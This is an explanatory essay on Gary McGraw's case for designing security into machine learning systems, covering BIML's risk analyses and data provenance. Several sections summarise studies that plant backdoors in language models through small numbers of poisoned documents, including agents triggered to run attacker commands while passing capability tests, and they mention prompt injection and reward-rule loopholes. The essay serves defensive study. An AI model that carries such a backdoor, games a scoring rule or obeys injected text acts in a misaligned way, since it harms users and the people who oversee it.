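# Gary McGraw's case for building security into machine learning systems

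## What does "building security in" mean, and why does McGraw apply it to machine learning?

Gary McGraw is a computer scientist who helped found software security, the discipline of engineering software to keep working correctly under attack. He worked from 1995 to 2016 at Cigital, a software security consulting firm, and was its chief technology officer for most of that time. In 2019 he co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a non-profit research group in Virginia.

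Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. McGraw argues that the people who build such systems are repeating a mistake from the early years of software security by focusing on one attack after another. He wants them to find and manage security risks while they design and build a system, instead of protecting it after release. He calls this building security in, and he developed it for ordinary software long before he applied it to machine learning.

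### Penetrate and patch

In the 1990s, companies mostly thought about security after release. In the usual routine, which McGraw (1997) described in *Testing for security during development*, a "tiger team" of friendly attackers tried to get into a company's systems. When the team succeeded, the company patched only the hole the team had used, and then the process repeated. McGraw called this "penetrate and patch".

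METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*, a set of university course notes, lists four weaknesses of this routine. Developers can only patch the problems they know about, patches often introduce new problems, they often treat a symptom and leave the cause, and many never reach the machines that need them. The routine is still appealing because every patch looks like progress, while its weaknesses take longer to notice.

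*Introduction to Software Security*, the opening chapter of John Viega and McGraw's *Building Secure Software* (2001), reproduces counts of new vulnerabilities published on the Bugtraq mailing list: 167 in 1998, 578 in 1999 and 769 in the first nine months of 2000. Because these are counts of reports, some of the rise may come from more people looking. Viega and McGraw blamed the software itself. A firewall, which controls the traffic entering a network, doesn't help if it lets outsiders reach an application with exploitable code. Encryption protects data in transit, but attackers prefer to target the programs at either end.

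Their remedy was to start early, know the threats, design for security, and subject the design to objective risk analysis and testing. They wrote that nobody can prove a moderately complex system is secure, and that security competes with cost, ease of use and time to market. They treated security as risk management and aimed for code that is "as secure as necessary".

In his 2004 article *Software Security*, McGraw illustrated the choice with the buffer overflow, which happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. An attacker can use the spillover to take control. A company can monitor the web traffic arriving at its server and block whatever looks like an attempt to cause an overflow, or it can fix the code. McGraw saw some value in monitoring but thought fixing the code was better. The traffic monitor is an added-on defence, meaning one placed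 around a finished system without changing its design. Operations staff use such tools because they run software they did not write, and McGraw wanted the builders to leave them less to defend.

Not everyone in the field agreed about the priorities. Hoglund (2002), in a printed exchange with McGraw, objected that secure coding would never yield software entirely free of bugs and would do nothing about the virus that somebody releases tomorrow, so added tools should always play a part. McGraw gave a good deal of ground on this. His 2004 article called for progress on both fronts in the short run and recommended monitoring software in use, "regardless of the strength of design and implementation". The disagreement was over where the main effort should go. (The two men wrote a book together that same year.)

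### Bugs and flaws

McGraw's case for working on the design rests on the distinction between bugs, which are mistakes in the code, and flaws, which are mistakes in the design. A flaw can remain even when every line of code is correct.

*Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014), a report that McGraw co-wrote, gives an example of a bug and an example of a flaw. The bug is an off-by-one error, in which a program tries to access an item just past the end of a list. A programmer can usually correct it with a tiny edit. The flaw is in the design of a website that requires a password on its login page but shows an inner page to anyone who types that page's unadvertised address. The login code and the code that serves the inner page both work, but the designers never required a check on the inner page because they assumed that nobody would find its address.

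The line between bugs and flaws is blurry, as other practitioners told McGraw on a mailing list in February 2006. Crocker (2006), in *Bugs and flaws*, argued that a coding error is a low-level design error, because software has no manufacturing stage at which a sound design could go wrong. Chris Wysopal, in the same thread, thought "design defect" and "implementation defect" would be clearer. McGraw accepted that his terms mark the two ends of a range with no clear dividing line, but he kept them because he thought the field was neglecting architecture and a separate word would draw attention to it. In the glossary of his next book, he attributed 50% of software security problems to flaws. Because that figure depends on where the line is drawn, it is safer to read it as "a large share" than as a measurement.

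### The seven touchpoints

That book, *Software Security: Building Security In* (2006), turns the idea into seven practices, which McGraw calls touchpoints. Each applies to something that a software project produces anyway, such as a design or source code, so a firm can adopt them whatever its development process. In a summary for Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, McGraw numbered them by effectiveness and importance:

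1. Code review: people and automated tools search the source code for bugs.
2. Architectural risk analysis: analysts go through the design, write down its assumptions, and rank what could go wrong.
3. Penetration testing: testers attack the software in its real surroundings.
4. Risk-based security testing: testers check the security features, then probe the system using known patterns of attack.
5. Abuse cases: the team describes how the system behaves under attack, including what it must protect, from whom and for how long.
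6. Security requirements: the team writes security into the statement of what the software must do.
7. Security operations: staff watch the running system for attacks and pass what they learn back to the developers.

The order is not chronological, since requirements come sixth even though a project normally starts with them. According to AgileConnection's *Software Security*, a review of the book, McGraw considers the top two absolutely critical. They catch different kinds of defect: code review catches bugs, and architectural risk analysis (often called threat modelling) catches flaws.

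Testing alone could not do the second job. Someone outside the system tries inputs and looks at the results, and an automated tool tries known attacks. A flaw may cause no visible failure, because the system is doing what its designers intended. A tool that followed links from the front page of the website above would never request the hidden address, so it would report no problem there. McGraw concluded that passing a simple, ready-made penetration test reveals little about a system's security, while failing one means very deep trouble. He found such tests more useful when analysts had first worked out from the design where to look.

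### What firms did in practice

The touchpoints were recommendations from McGraw, an officer of a firm that sold such advice. In 2008 he set out to observe what companies were doing. He, Brian Chess and Sammy Migues interviewed the executives in charge of nine software security programmes, and in 2009 they published the result as the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM. In *The Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, McGraw and Chess named seven of the firms, including Google, Microsoft and Wells Fargo.

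McGraw, Chess and Migues explained their method in *Nine Things Everybody Does*. They knew of 24 large programmes and chose the nine they considered most advanced: four in financial services, three at software vendors and two at technology firms. All three attended every interview and took notes separately. Each then reduced the notes to lists of activities, and together they reconciled the lists, merged them across firms and counted how many firms did each activity. They sorted the resulting 110 activities into 12 practices and three levels of maturity.

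Only nine of the 110 activities were common to all nine firms. These included having the central security group lead reviews of software architecture and hiring outside penetration testers. No code review activity was among them, although McGraw's book had put code review first. The most common code review activity was an ad hoc review of high-risk applications. An observational study can show that firms' practice differs from its authors' advice in this way. The three authors said they could not conclude that the nine activities were necessary, only that highly successful programmes commonly had them. Interviews of this kind also do not establish whether the activities reduce harm.

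In *BSIMM*, McGraw still describes the project as a reflection of software security, not a "how to" guide. He last worked on it directly for the ninth edition. The security company Black Duck now runs it and published the latest edition, the *BSIMM16 Report* (2026). The report covers 111 organisations, whose 223,700 developers build about 91,200 applications, and, by Black Duck's count, documents 128 activities. Black Duck (2026) also announced that AI had, for the first time, outweighed every other influence on the firms' security priorities. 12% more organisations were ranking risks to decide where they could safely use code written by a language model. Much of this concerns ordinary software written with AI, which is a different problem from securing a machine learning system itself.

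### Machine learning in brief

In machine learning, people collect examples and let a program find the regularities in them, instead of writing out the rules as a programmer does in ordinary software. McGraw has used the example of a bank that wants help deciding whom to lend to. Its training data might be past loan applications and a record of who repaid. The learning algorithm works through those examples and adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's answers roughly fit the record. Those numbers, and the structure that holds them, make up the model. The bank then gives the model an input, such as a new application, and gets back an output, such as an estimate of the chance of repayment.

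Many organisations skip most of this work by starting from a foundation model, a large model that one company trains on broad data and others use to build their own applications. Chatbots, for instance, run on large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text. Sometimes an organisation trains the foundation model a little further for a narrower task, which engineers call fine-tuning. Organisations that build on a model also inherit its flaws.

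### The same pattern again

McGraw worked on AI for his 1995 doctorate at Indiana University, writing a thesis under the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter on how a program could perceive letters of the alphabet. In January 2019 he retired from the software company Synopsys and set up BIML with three associates. He told The Parallax that year, in *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*, that many people were building machine learning systems without really thinking about security, which reminded him of software in the early 1990s.

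McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, also compared press coverage of machine learning attacks with the years when reporters breathlessly covered each new software exploit and hardly anyone worked on the underlying engineering. Researchers would demonstrate a striking attack, such as putting tape on a stop sign so that a car's vision system read it as a speed limit, and excited reports would follow until the next attack. McGraw thought enthusiasm partly explained the neglect of security in machine learning. In 2020 he told IEEE, the engineers' professional association, that faster machines and bigger data sets had made old methods do impressive things, and that people were too pleased with the results to think about the risks.

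McGraw had less evidence of security failures in machine learning than he'd had in software. Viega and McGraw could point to hundreds of reported security holes in products that people were using. When The Parallax asked about hacking incidents against machine learning, McGraw answered with academic papers, and the 2020 report called the attacks behind the headlines theoretical. One public failure that did fit his account was Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began producing bigoted messages after internet trolls fed it so much abuse. Mostly, though, McGraw was giving an early warning based on a pattern he had seen in software.

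BIML set out its programme in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in the magazine *Computer* that August. McGraw and his colleagues observed that most earlier work had dealt with particular attacks on running systems or with keeping an existing system safe in operation. They encouraged both kinds of work, but their own question was how to secure machine learning systems "proactively while we are designing and building them".

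They began by sorting the known attacks into six categories. An attacker either manipulates a system, changing what it does, or extracts a secret from it, and can target the input, the training data or the model. They meant the categories to help engineers compare designs.

| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Alter a stop sign so that the system misreads it | Work back from a face-recognition score to a picture of the face |
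| Training data | Publish bogus data to distort later medical diagnoses | Recover details of the records behind a trained model |
| Model | Release a free model with hidden behaviour for others to adopt | Copy a company's private model |

Most of the research literature at the time was about manipulated inputs. Tay was a case of data poisoning, the manipulation of training data. The group found few published examples of attackers tampering with a model itself, but expected more because developers often reuse models that others have released.

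The article also describes a weakness in how developers test models. They usually evaluate a model on examples held back from the same collection as the training data. A good score shows that the model has not simply memorised its training examples, but it does not guarantee that the model will handle different kinds of input, which attackers look for. This resembles McGraw's old complaint that passing a penetration test reveals little about the cases nobody thought to try.

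McGraw and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was representation, the form in which a model encodes its inputs. If the encoding mixes irrelevant detail with what matters, faint noise in a picture of a turtle can make the system classify it as a rifle. They suggested removing such detail before the input reaches the model, and scoring each input for how typical it is of the training data, which would give some warning when the system is extrapolating. In a passage headed "Wild speculation", they noted that human hearing and sight also take in only a limited band of signals. These ideas were a working hypothesis, and the article reports no experiment testing them. They are also slightly at odds with McGraw's 2004 article, which classed input filtering as a reactive method. A filter tries to block malicious input, whereas here the designers would choose how the system treats every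 input, but a sceptic could fairly call that distinction thin.

The remaining task was an architectural risk analysis of a typical machine learning system. BIML published the analysis in January 2020. The *Computer* article had already hinted at the group's emphasis on data. It criticized researchers for focusing mostly on the learning model and neglecting the data, even though the data were known to be crucial to how a trained system behaves.

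## Why does he say that the data is the program, and what does that change for security?

McGraw's emphasis on data follows from how he explains machine learning. In slides for a July 2022 talk, he gave the example of finding triangles. A programmer who knows how to find them can tell the computer to look for three intersecting line segments. A machine learning developer gives the system several triangles and hopes it arrives at a reasonable method. McGraw calls the first approach HOW and the second WHAT.

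McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) took the argument further in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, published on the law and national security site Lawfare. They advise people to use machine learning only when they have plenty of WHAT and don't know HOW. Nobody can write clear rules for recognising a tiger in a photograph, so developers collect a huge number of tiger pictures, and training turns them into a machine that recognises tigers. The training software contains nothing about tigers, because everything the machine has learned about them came from the pictures.

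"The data is the program" summarizes McGraw's view but is not a quotation from him. The Lawfare article says, "What matters more is not source code but source data." Source code is the definitive record of what ordinary software does, but a language model's predictions come from numbers condensed from its training data.

Dan Geer, the security researcher who co-wrote the article, had made much the same point in an earlier white paper with Andrew Burt. In O'Reilly's *How machine learning impacts information security*, Burt said that as models replace written instructions, there will be less source code and more source data. The idea is older than BIML. In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, argued that a neural network is a new kind of software. Its source code is mostly the training data plus an outline of the network, and training compiles them into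 the finished program. Karpathy was writing about software development in general, while McGraw asks what the change means for security.

Because the data is the program, a system can go wrong without a coding error. In their 2020 risk analysis, McGraw and colleagues described a well-known program that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow instead. In McGraw's older vocabulary, this is closer to a flaw than a bug, and an engineer looking for it would have to examine the pictures.

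### What engineers have to protect

For machine learning, McGraw starts with architectural risk analysis instead of code review, which is his first touchpoint for ordinary software. In *Expert Insights*, a 2020 article for Dark Reading, he said the reasons "should be mostly obvious" and pointed to the importance of data. A year earlier, he had explained more fully to The Parallax that most people use published algorithms and that the "real trick" is choosing the data to train them on. Learning algorithms are still software, as McGraw reminded his interviewer, so code review can find ordinary bugs in them. But it can't show a bank whether somebody altered the loan records used to train its model.

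McGraw estimated in the Dark Reading article that data account for "60% or more" of the security risk in a machine learning system, and that the learning algorithms, source code and other technical parts account for the rest. He gave this as his own view and didn't publish how he arrived at it. Only 33 (42%) of the 78 risks that BIML listed fall under raw data, dataset assembly, datasets and inputs, so the estimate isn't a simple count of those risks. He may have given more weight to the serious ones, but he didn't say so.

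McGraw's estimate covers test data and the data a system receives in use, as well as training data, so a doctored stop sign counts as a data risk. That broad definition makes 60% less surprising, and the figure is best read as an experienced engineer's judgement about where to look first.

McGraw and colleagues want companies to manage data the way careful firms manage source code. Programmers have good tools for storing every version of their code and scanning it for vulnerabilities. Careful firms also keep the tools that turned each version into a product, so that they can rebuild an old release when somebody finds a security flaw in it. Similarly, a company that could rebuild last year's training set could check whether it contained a suspicious batch of records.

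Such a company would also need to know the data's provenance, meaning where they came from and who has handled them since. Burt added that traditional security treats integrity as a yes-or-no question of whether somebody tampered with a file, whereas data represent the world only to some degree. A dataset that nobody has tampered with can therefore still be a poor guide to its subject.

BIML's 2020 report advises engineers to control access to their data by asking who can reach it and why, but says that such controls are not really feasible for public sources. A company that trains on the public web can't restrict who writes web pages the way a bank can restrict who edits its loan records. Customers who build on someone else's foundation model often can't see what went into it. In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), McGraw proposed that regulators make model builders disclose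 their training data, much as food companies list ingredients. He thought this would give buyers some idea of what the machine had become, though it wouldn't explain how the machine works.

When a company trains a model on confidential records, parts of those records end up inside the model, and an attacker may be able to work them out through normal use, even if the company later locks the original file away. A person may also have a legal right to have their record removed. According to the 2020 report, removing it from a trained model usually means training again without it, which is expensive and often infeasible.

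A system that keeps learning after release stays exposed for as long as it runs. Attackers can slowly "retrain" it through the inputs they send, without access to the original dataset. Tay's users did something similar, quickly and in public. In his 2022 slides, McGraw describes systems that stop learning before release as easier to secure.

### Testing the claim on poisoned data

If a model's behaviour comes from its data, an attacker who changes a little of that data might be able to change what the model does. BIML advises engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control. Researchers used to frame the problem the same way, which was fairly reassuring for big models because even 0.1% of a very large training set is a lot of text for an outsider to plant.

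In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. The team, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models received far more clean data.

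The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the model was meant to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens:

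| Model size | Training text | Poisoned share | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 1 token in 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 1 token in 619,000 |

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they planted other behaviours. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an existing model so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

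This complicates BIML's advice. An engineer who calculates that an attacker controls less than 0.001% of the data might well stop worrying, which would have been a mistake in these experiments. For backdoors, it makes more sense to ask how many documents an attacker could insert. The fraction still matters for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the decline in a language model's ability to predict ordinary text as roughly a power of the poisoned fraction.

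The 2025 result has important limits. Anthropic itself called the planted behaviour low-stakes and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant. Further training on clean data weakened another of their backdoors. Anthropic added that attackers' main difficulty is getting their documents into a training set at all, and that defenders can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to an approach.

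Two studies from 2026 address these gaps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that text planted by outsiders would have about a 0.13% chance of getting through on any one web page, after allowing for pages that outsiders can't alter and for developers' filters. Most planted text would never reach a model, but they concluded that a persistent attacker could still get enough of it through.

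The same researchers then studied post-training in models that had been poisoned to prefer one company over a competitor. Clean post-training seemed to remove more of the effect from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger appeared, an agent could run a command chosen by the attacker, which is much more serious than producing gibberish. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. In the strongest setting, the attack succeeded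 on 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

The two studies planted different behaviours and measured them differently, which may explain why their findings about size differ. Hu and colleagues also did not show that 250 documents are enough for a dangerous backdoor. Their 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in the 2025 study. When they cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time, but at a rate far below 92.7%.

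Even so, the poisoning experiments support McGraw's central point quite strongly. In each case the researchers changed a model's behaviour by changing its data and left the training software alone, so even a perfect code review would not have found the attack.

### Models trained on model output

Data can also go bad without an attacker. Language models produce confident mistakes, people post them online, and developers collect them to train the next generation of models. McGraw calls this recursive pollution. In his piece with Farrow, he called it the most important of the top ten risks in BIML's 2024 report and compared it to the feedback when a guitarist stands too close to an amplifier. BIML had raised the problem in 2020, citing a rumour that Google had once trained its translation system on pages the system itself had translated.

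McGraw's main evidence was work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models deteriorate when each generation learns from the output of the one before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) later found that errors kept growing when new model output replaced the old data each time, but levelled off when the new output was added to the original data. Keeping the original data limits the damage but doesn't correct false statements in the data. It also gives developers a good reason to follow McGraw's advice on provenance, because they can only keep the original human data if they know which data those are.

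### Where the comparison with a program fails

Programmers write source code partly so that other people can read it, but nobody can read trillions of tokens. McGraw and colleagues accept that fully cleaning such a dataset may be impossible. Their group, BIML, still recommends "cleaning up our WHAT piles" in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), a newsletter introducing its latest paper.

A second obstacle, besides size, is that a training example may have no visible connection to the behaviour it helps produce, whereas a line of code has a definite meaning within a program. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German words, and after training on them alone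 the model never answered in German.

Then the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists that the original model had written for other users. The new model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and never on the others. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists provided a contrast, since training only on examples that mentioned Michael gave the model no basis for connecting the name with anything in particular.

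A reviewer checking these examples one at a time would have seen only numbers. A more careful reviewer who trained a test model on the suspicious lists alone would have judged them safe. Engineers who follow the advice to inspect data therefore also have to consider how the parts of a dataset act together, and they don't yet have a dependable way to do that.

The same data can also produce models that behave differently. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, is supposed to preserve the code's meaning on any machine, but training doesn't guarantee that the data alone will determine what a model does. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the same amount of text and the same poisoned share, and the attack succeeded about seven times as often on the largest as on the smallest.

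Code has a larger role in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts, a scoring rule, often an ordinary program, grades them, and training favours whatever scored well. Hu's agents went through a stage like this, with automatic checks on whether they had completed computer tasks. If the scoring program has a loophole, a model can learn to exploit it even when nobody has tampered with any data. Such a loophole is an ordinary software defect, and code review, McGraw's first touchpoint, is a sensible way to look for it. The case for giving code review a lower priority weakens as a developer relies more on this kind of training.

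Prompts also complicate the comparison, because they steer a model after training. McGraw describes prompting as a third stage of learning, one that makes no deep changes to the network. He could reply that a prompt is data too, and his 60% estimate does include the data a system operates on. The slogan would still be true, but it would blur a distinction engineers need between training data, which a company can check before release, and prompts, which keep arriving from strangers for as long as the product is in use.

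McGraw often presents all this alongside a stronger claim. In a 2024 article with Farrow, he said that language models don't reason or understand and only predict the next words. The Lawfare article likewise says that their output may look like reasoning but isn't. That position has become much harder to hold, because in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that human researchers had failed to prove for decades, and computers have checked some of those proofs step by step. Even if this is only very sophisticated prediction, such prediction can do much of what people normally mean by reasoning.

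His security argument doesn't depend on whether models reason. Poisoned data can plant a hidden behaviour in a model either way, and a capable agent with a backdoor is more dangerous than a feeble one. However, reasoning does weaken the slogan somewhat. If a model can work out things that appear nowhere in its training examples, engineers will learn less about its behaviour from studying the data and will have to focus more on what the system is allowed to do.

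## How does an architectural risk analysis of a machine learning system work?

Knowing that data carry much of the risk doesn't tell an engineer what to check in a particular system. McGraw and colleagues wrote their January 2020 report to help with that. They drew a generic machine learning system, went through it part by part, and listed 78 things that could go wrong. They thought each real system deserved its own analysis, but they expected the generic risks to turn up in almost any of them, so an engineer could start from their list instead of a blank page. (They also confessed that they had mostly done the work to organise their own thinking.)

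### Drawing the system

The drawing has nine components, joined by arrows that show how information moves. In dataset assembly, engineers clean and encode raw data from the world to make datasets for training and testing. A learning algorithm processes the training data, and evaluation checks the result, which becomes the trained model. Once the system is in use, an inference algorithm runs the model on new inputs to produce outputs.

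To show that the drawing fits a real product, McGraw and colleagues mapped it onto the neural network behind Google Translate. The table also lists how many risks McGraw counted for each component in his slides for a July 2023 talk.

| Component | In Google's translation system | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Text from sources such as Wikipedia and news sites | 13 |
| Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences in two languages and splitting words into pieces | 8 |
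| Datasets | The sentence pairs, divided into training and test sets | 7 |
| Learning algorithm | The networks that learn to translate | 11 |
| Evaluation | Scoring translations until the scores are consistent | 7 |
| Inputs | A sentence to translate | 5 |
| Model | The trained network, with millions of learned numbers | 5 |
| Inference algorithm | The service that people use as Google Translate | 5 |
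| Outputs | The translated sentence | 7 |

Another ten risks apply to the system as a whole, which brings the total to 78. One is error propagation, in which a model's mistake feeds into a larger decision. Developers who tested the model on its own may not know how much harm the mistake does there.

Each risk has a label made up of its component, a number and a short description, so data:1:poisoning is the first risk listed for datasets. The labels make it easy to refer to a risk in a design document and to see how several risks combine in one attack. For example, a malicious employee who poisons a badly protected training set exploits data:1:poisoning, data:4:storage and system:8:insider.

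McGraw and colleagues also suggest controls, or measures that reduce a risk. If a system depends on a sensor, they recommend adding a second one of a different kind. If a system keeps learning in use, its operators can periodically reset it to a known state. But they explicitly identify controls for only 18 of the 78 risks, and for none of the output or system-wide ones. In Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, McGraw explained that the analysis was more about identifying risks than about fixing them, and that identifying them was "more than half the battle". That seems optimistic for some risks, such as inference:2:inscrutability, the risk that nobody understands why a model does what it does. Identifying this risk doesn't show an engineer how to design a system that avoids it.

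### The top ten

After going through the components, the group chose the ten risks it considered most important:

1. Adversarial examples: an attacker makes small changes to an input so that the system misreads it.
2. Data poisoning: an attacker alters the data the system learns from.
3. Online system manipulation: an attacker gradually retrains a system that keeps learning in use.
4. Transfer learning attack: a compromised base model passes its behaviour on to systems built from it.
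5. Data confidentiality: secrets in the training data leak out through the model.
6. Data trustworthiness: the data come from unreliable or unsuitable sources.
7. Reproducibility: nobody can repeat the work and get the same result.
8. Overfitting: the model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.
9. Encoding integrity: the way engineers process the data biases what the model learns.
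10. Output integrity: an attacker changes the system's answer before it reaches the user.

McGraw and colleagues gave no scores for likelihood or damage, so the order rests on their judgement. They put adversarial examples first even though they complained that these examples got so much attention that everything else was being overlooked.

Overfitting and poor reproducibility are engineering failures that can occur without an attacker. McGraw and colleagues included them because they regard security as a property of the whole system and think an unreliable, fragile system cannot be secure. Overfitting also makes an attacker's job easier, since a small change to a memorised example may be enough to fool the model. Poor reproducibility helps an attacker less directly. According to the report, training the same model on a different graphics chip can produce dramatically different results. A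 team used to unexplained differences could easily overlook one caused deliberately.

This view is so broad that the list of risks includes almost anything that might go wrong, even bad publicity. A security team that tries to handle the whole list will soon be doing work that belongs to other people.

The second half of the report applies ten design principles that Viega and McGraw had adapted from work Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in the 1970s. One is to "fail securely", meaning that a system shouldn't become easier to attack when something goes wrong. Suppose a classifier is unsure whether a picture shows a cat. Reporting its low confidence helps an honest user, but an attacker can alter the picture repeatedly and watch the score to learn which changes work. McGraw and colleagues therefore advise against sending low-confidence results to untrusted users. They admit that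 this constrains ordinary engineering, and that people may misuse a system that gives no confidence scores.

### Counting the data risks

The list can be used as a rough check on the claim that data matter most. Raw data, dataset assembly and datasets account for 28 of the 78 risks, or 36%. That is the largest group in the drawing, but well below McGraw's 60%.

However, the number of risks listed for a component doesn't measure how dangerous it is, because risks can differ in severity and authors can split one risk into two or merge two into one. The learning algorithm has 11 risks and datasets have seven, yet McGraw and colleagues consider the algorithm far less of a danger than the data. Two of those 11 concern hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, and another author might have combined them. The total is also slightly uncertain because two inference risks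 share the number 3, which brings the report's labelled entries to 79.

The top ten gives a better idea of the weights, because the group had to choose. Six of the ten refer to at least one risk in the three data components. This ranking is still the group's own opinion, but other researchers have reached a similar view. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, written for RAND, a US research institute, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) divided generative AI systems into components in much the same way. They identified 31 classes of vulnerability and concluded that those in training data presented the greatest overall risk. They also recommended that engineers assess risk component by component during design, which is essentially McGraw's method.

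### An invented example

Suppose a firm buys access to a large language model, fine-tunes it on old support tickets, and plans to let it issue refunds of up to $50 without staff approval. Before anyone builds the assistant, an engineer reviews its components and finds six risks that change the design. The labels below come from the 2020 report.

The tickets contain names, addresses and sometimes card numbers, which the assistant might repeat to a stranger. This risk is labelled raw:1:data confidentiality. The firm decides to remove personal details before training and keep order histories in an ordinary database, which the assistant can consult after a customer logs in. This also makes deletion requests easier to honour, since the firm can delete a database record without retraining anything.

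Customers write much of the text in those tickets, so data:1:poisoning applies too. A fraudster could have filed hundreds of small complaints containing the same odd phrase, knowing that staff would refund most of them, and the model might learn to associate the phrase with a refund. After the poisoning experiments, the engineer can no longer safely assume that a few hundred tickets among so many are too few to plant a trigger, so the firm limits how many tickets it will use from any one customer. Someone with many accounts could get around the limit, but would have to work harder.

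The next risk, data:2:transfer, is that the purchased model already contains hidden behaviour. The firm can't rule this out, so it designs the assistant assuming that the model may misbehave. The model can access only order histories and the refund function.

The firm can test the assistant on old tickets it has held back, but those customers were writing to human staff, and few were trying to trick a machine. This is the risk labeled eval:2:bad eval data, in which the test set doesn't resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. The firm writes a second test set full of false claims and decides in advance what failure rate would stop the launch.

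Once the assistant is running, the person who wants the money also gives the account of what happened. McGraw and colleagues give a similar example under input:2:controlled input stream, in which a loan applicant has a reason to manipulate the system that judges them. They suggest using several sources that an attacker would find hard to control all at once. The firm therefore requires the courier's delivery record to support a claim before it pays.

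The last is system:9:API encoding, which covers the confusion of data with commands. A customer might write a message that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the firm, an attack now called prompt injection. So the firm lets the model propose only an order number and an amount. An ordinary program checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the amount is no more than $50. The engineer also adds a daily limit on total refunds, because a thousand bogus refunds at $50 each would cost $50,000.

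The exercise also shows that none of the 78 risks is specifically about how much authority to give the model, which is probably the most important decision here. Error propagation comes closest. The reason to limit that authority strictly comes from least privilege, one of the report's design principles, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. An engineer who worked through the risks but skipped the principles could miss the need for that limit.

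### What changed for language models

In January 2024 BIML published a second analysis, which adapted the original list to large language models and identified 81 risks. Recursive pollution, which the group had labelled raw:8:looping in 2020 and left out of its top ten, now ranked first. Engineers used to decide how to encode much of the data, but a language model builds most of its own representation during training, and people find the result hard to interpret.

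Cost made results harder to reproduce. McGraw told Farrow that nobody could afford to train two full-sized models to compare two datasets, because training one cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Researchers can make this comparison with smaller models, as the poisoning studies did, but then they have to ask whether the results hold at full size.

The biggest change was in who can do the analysis. In the drawing that McGraw and Farrow discuss, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation are inside a black box controlled by the company that built the foundation model. Of the 81 risks, 23 (28%) are in that box. The vendor has already decided how to handle them, and McGraw complained to Duo, a security company that publishes news, that vendors don't tell buyers what they decided. In TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, he said that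 the risks are embedded in both open and closed models. A buyer who can download all of a model's weights may still not know which documents it was trained on.

McGraw's proposed ingredients label would cover fine-tuning as well as the original training data. The 2024 report pairs each of the 23 risks with a suggestion for regulators, though McGraw admitted to Farrow that it was a little odd for him to ask for regulation. BIML wanted regulators to address the foundation models before downstream uses, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*.

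A label would help people spot an unsuitable model, but it would do much less about deliberate poisoning. A hospital could see whether a model had learned from medical journals or from internet forums, and a buyer could check whether the vendor's test questions also appeared in the training data. But an entry reading "public web pages" would be accurate even for a dataset that contained 250 planted documents, and a detailed list of sources might show attackers where to plant them.

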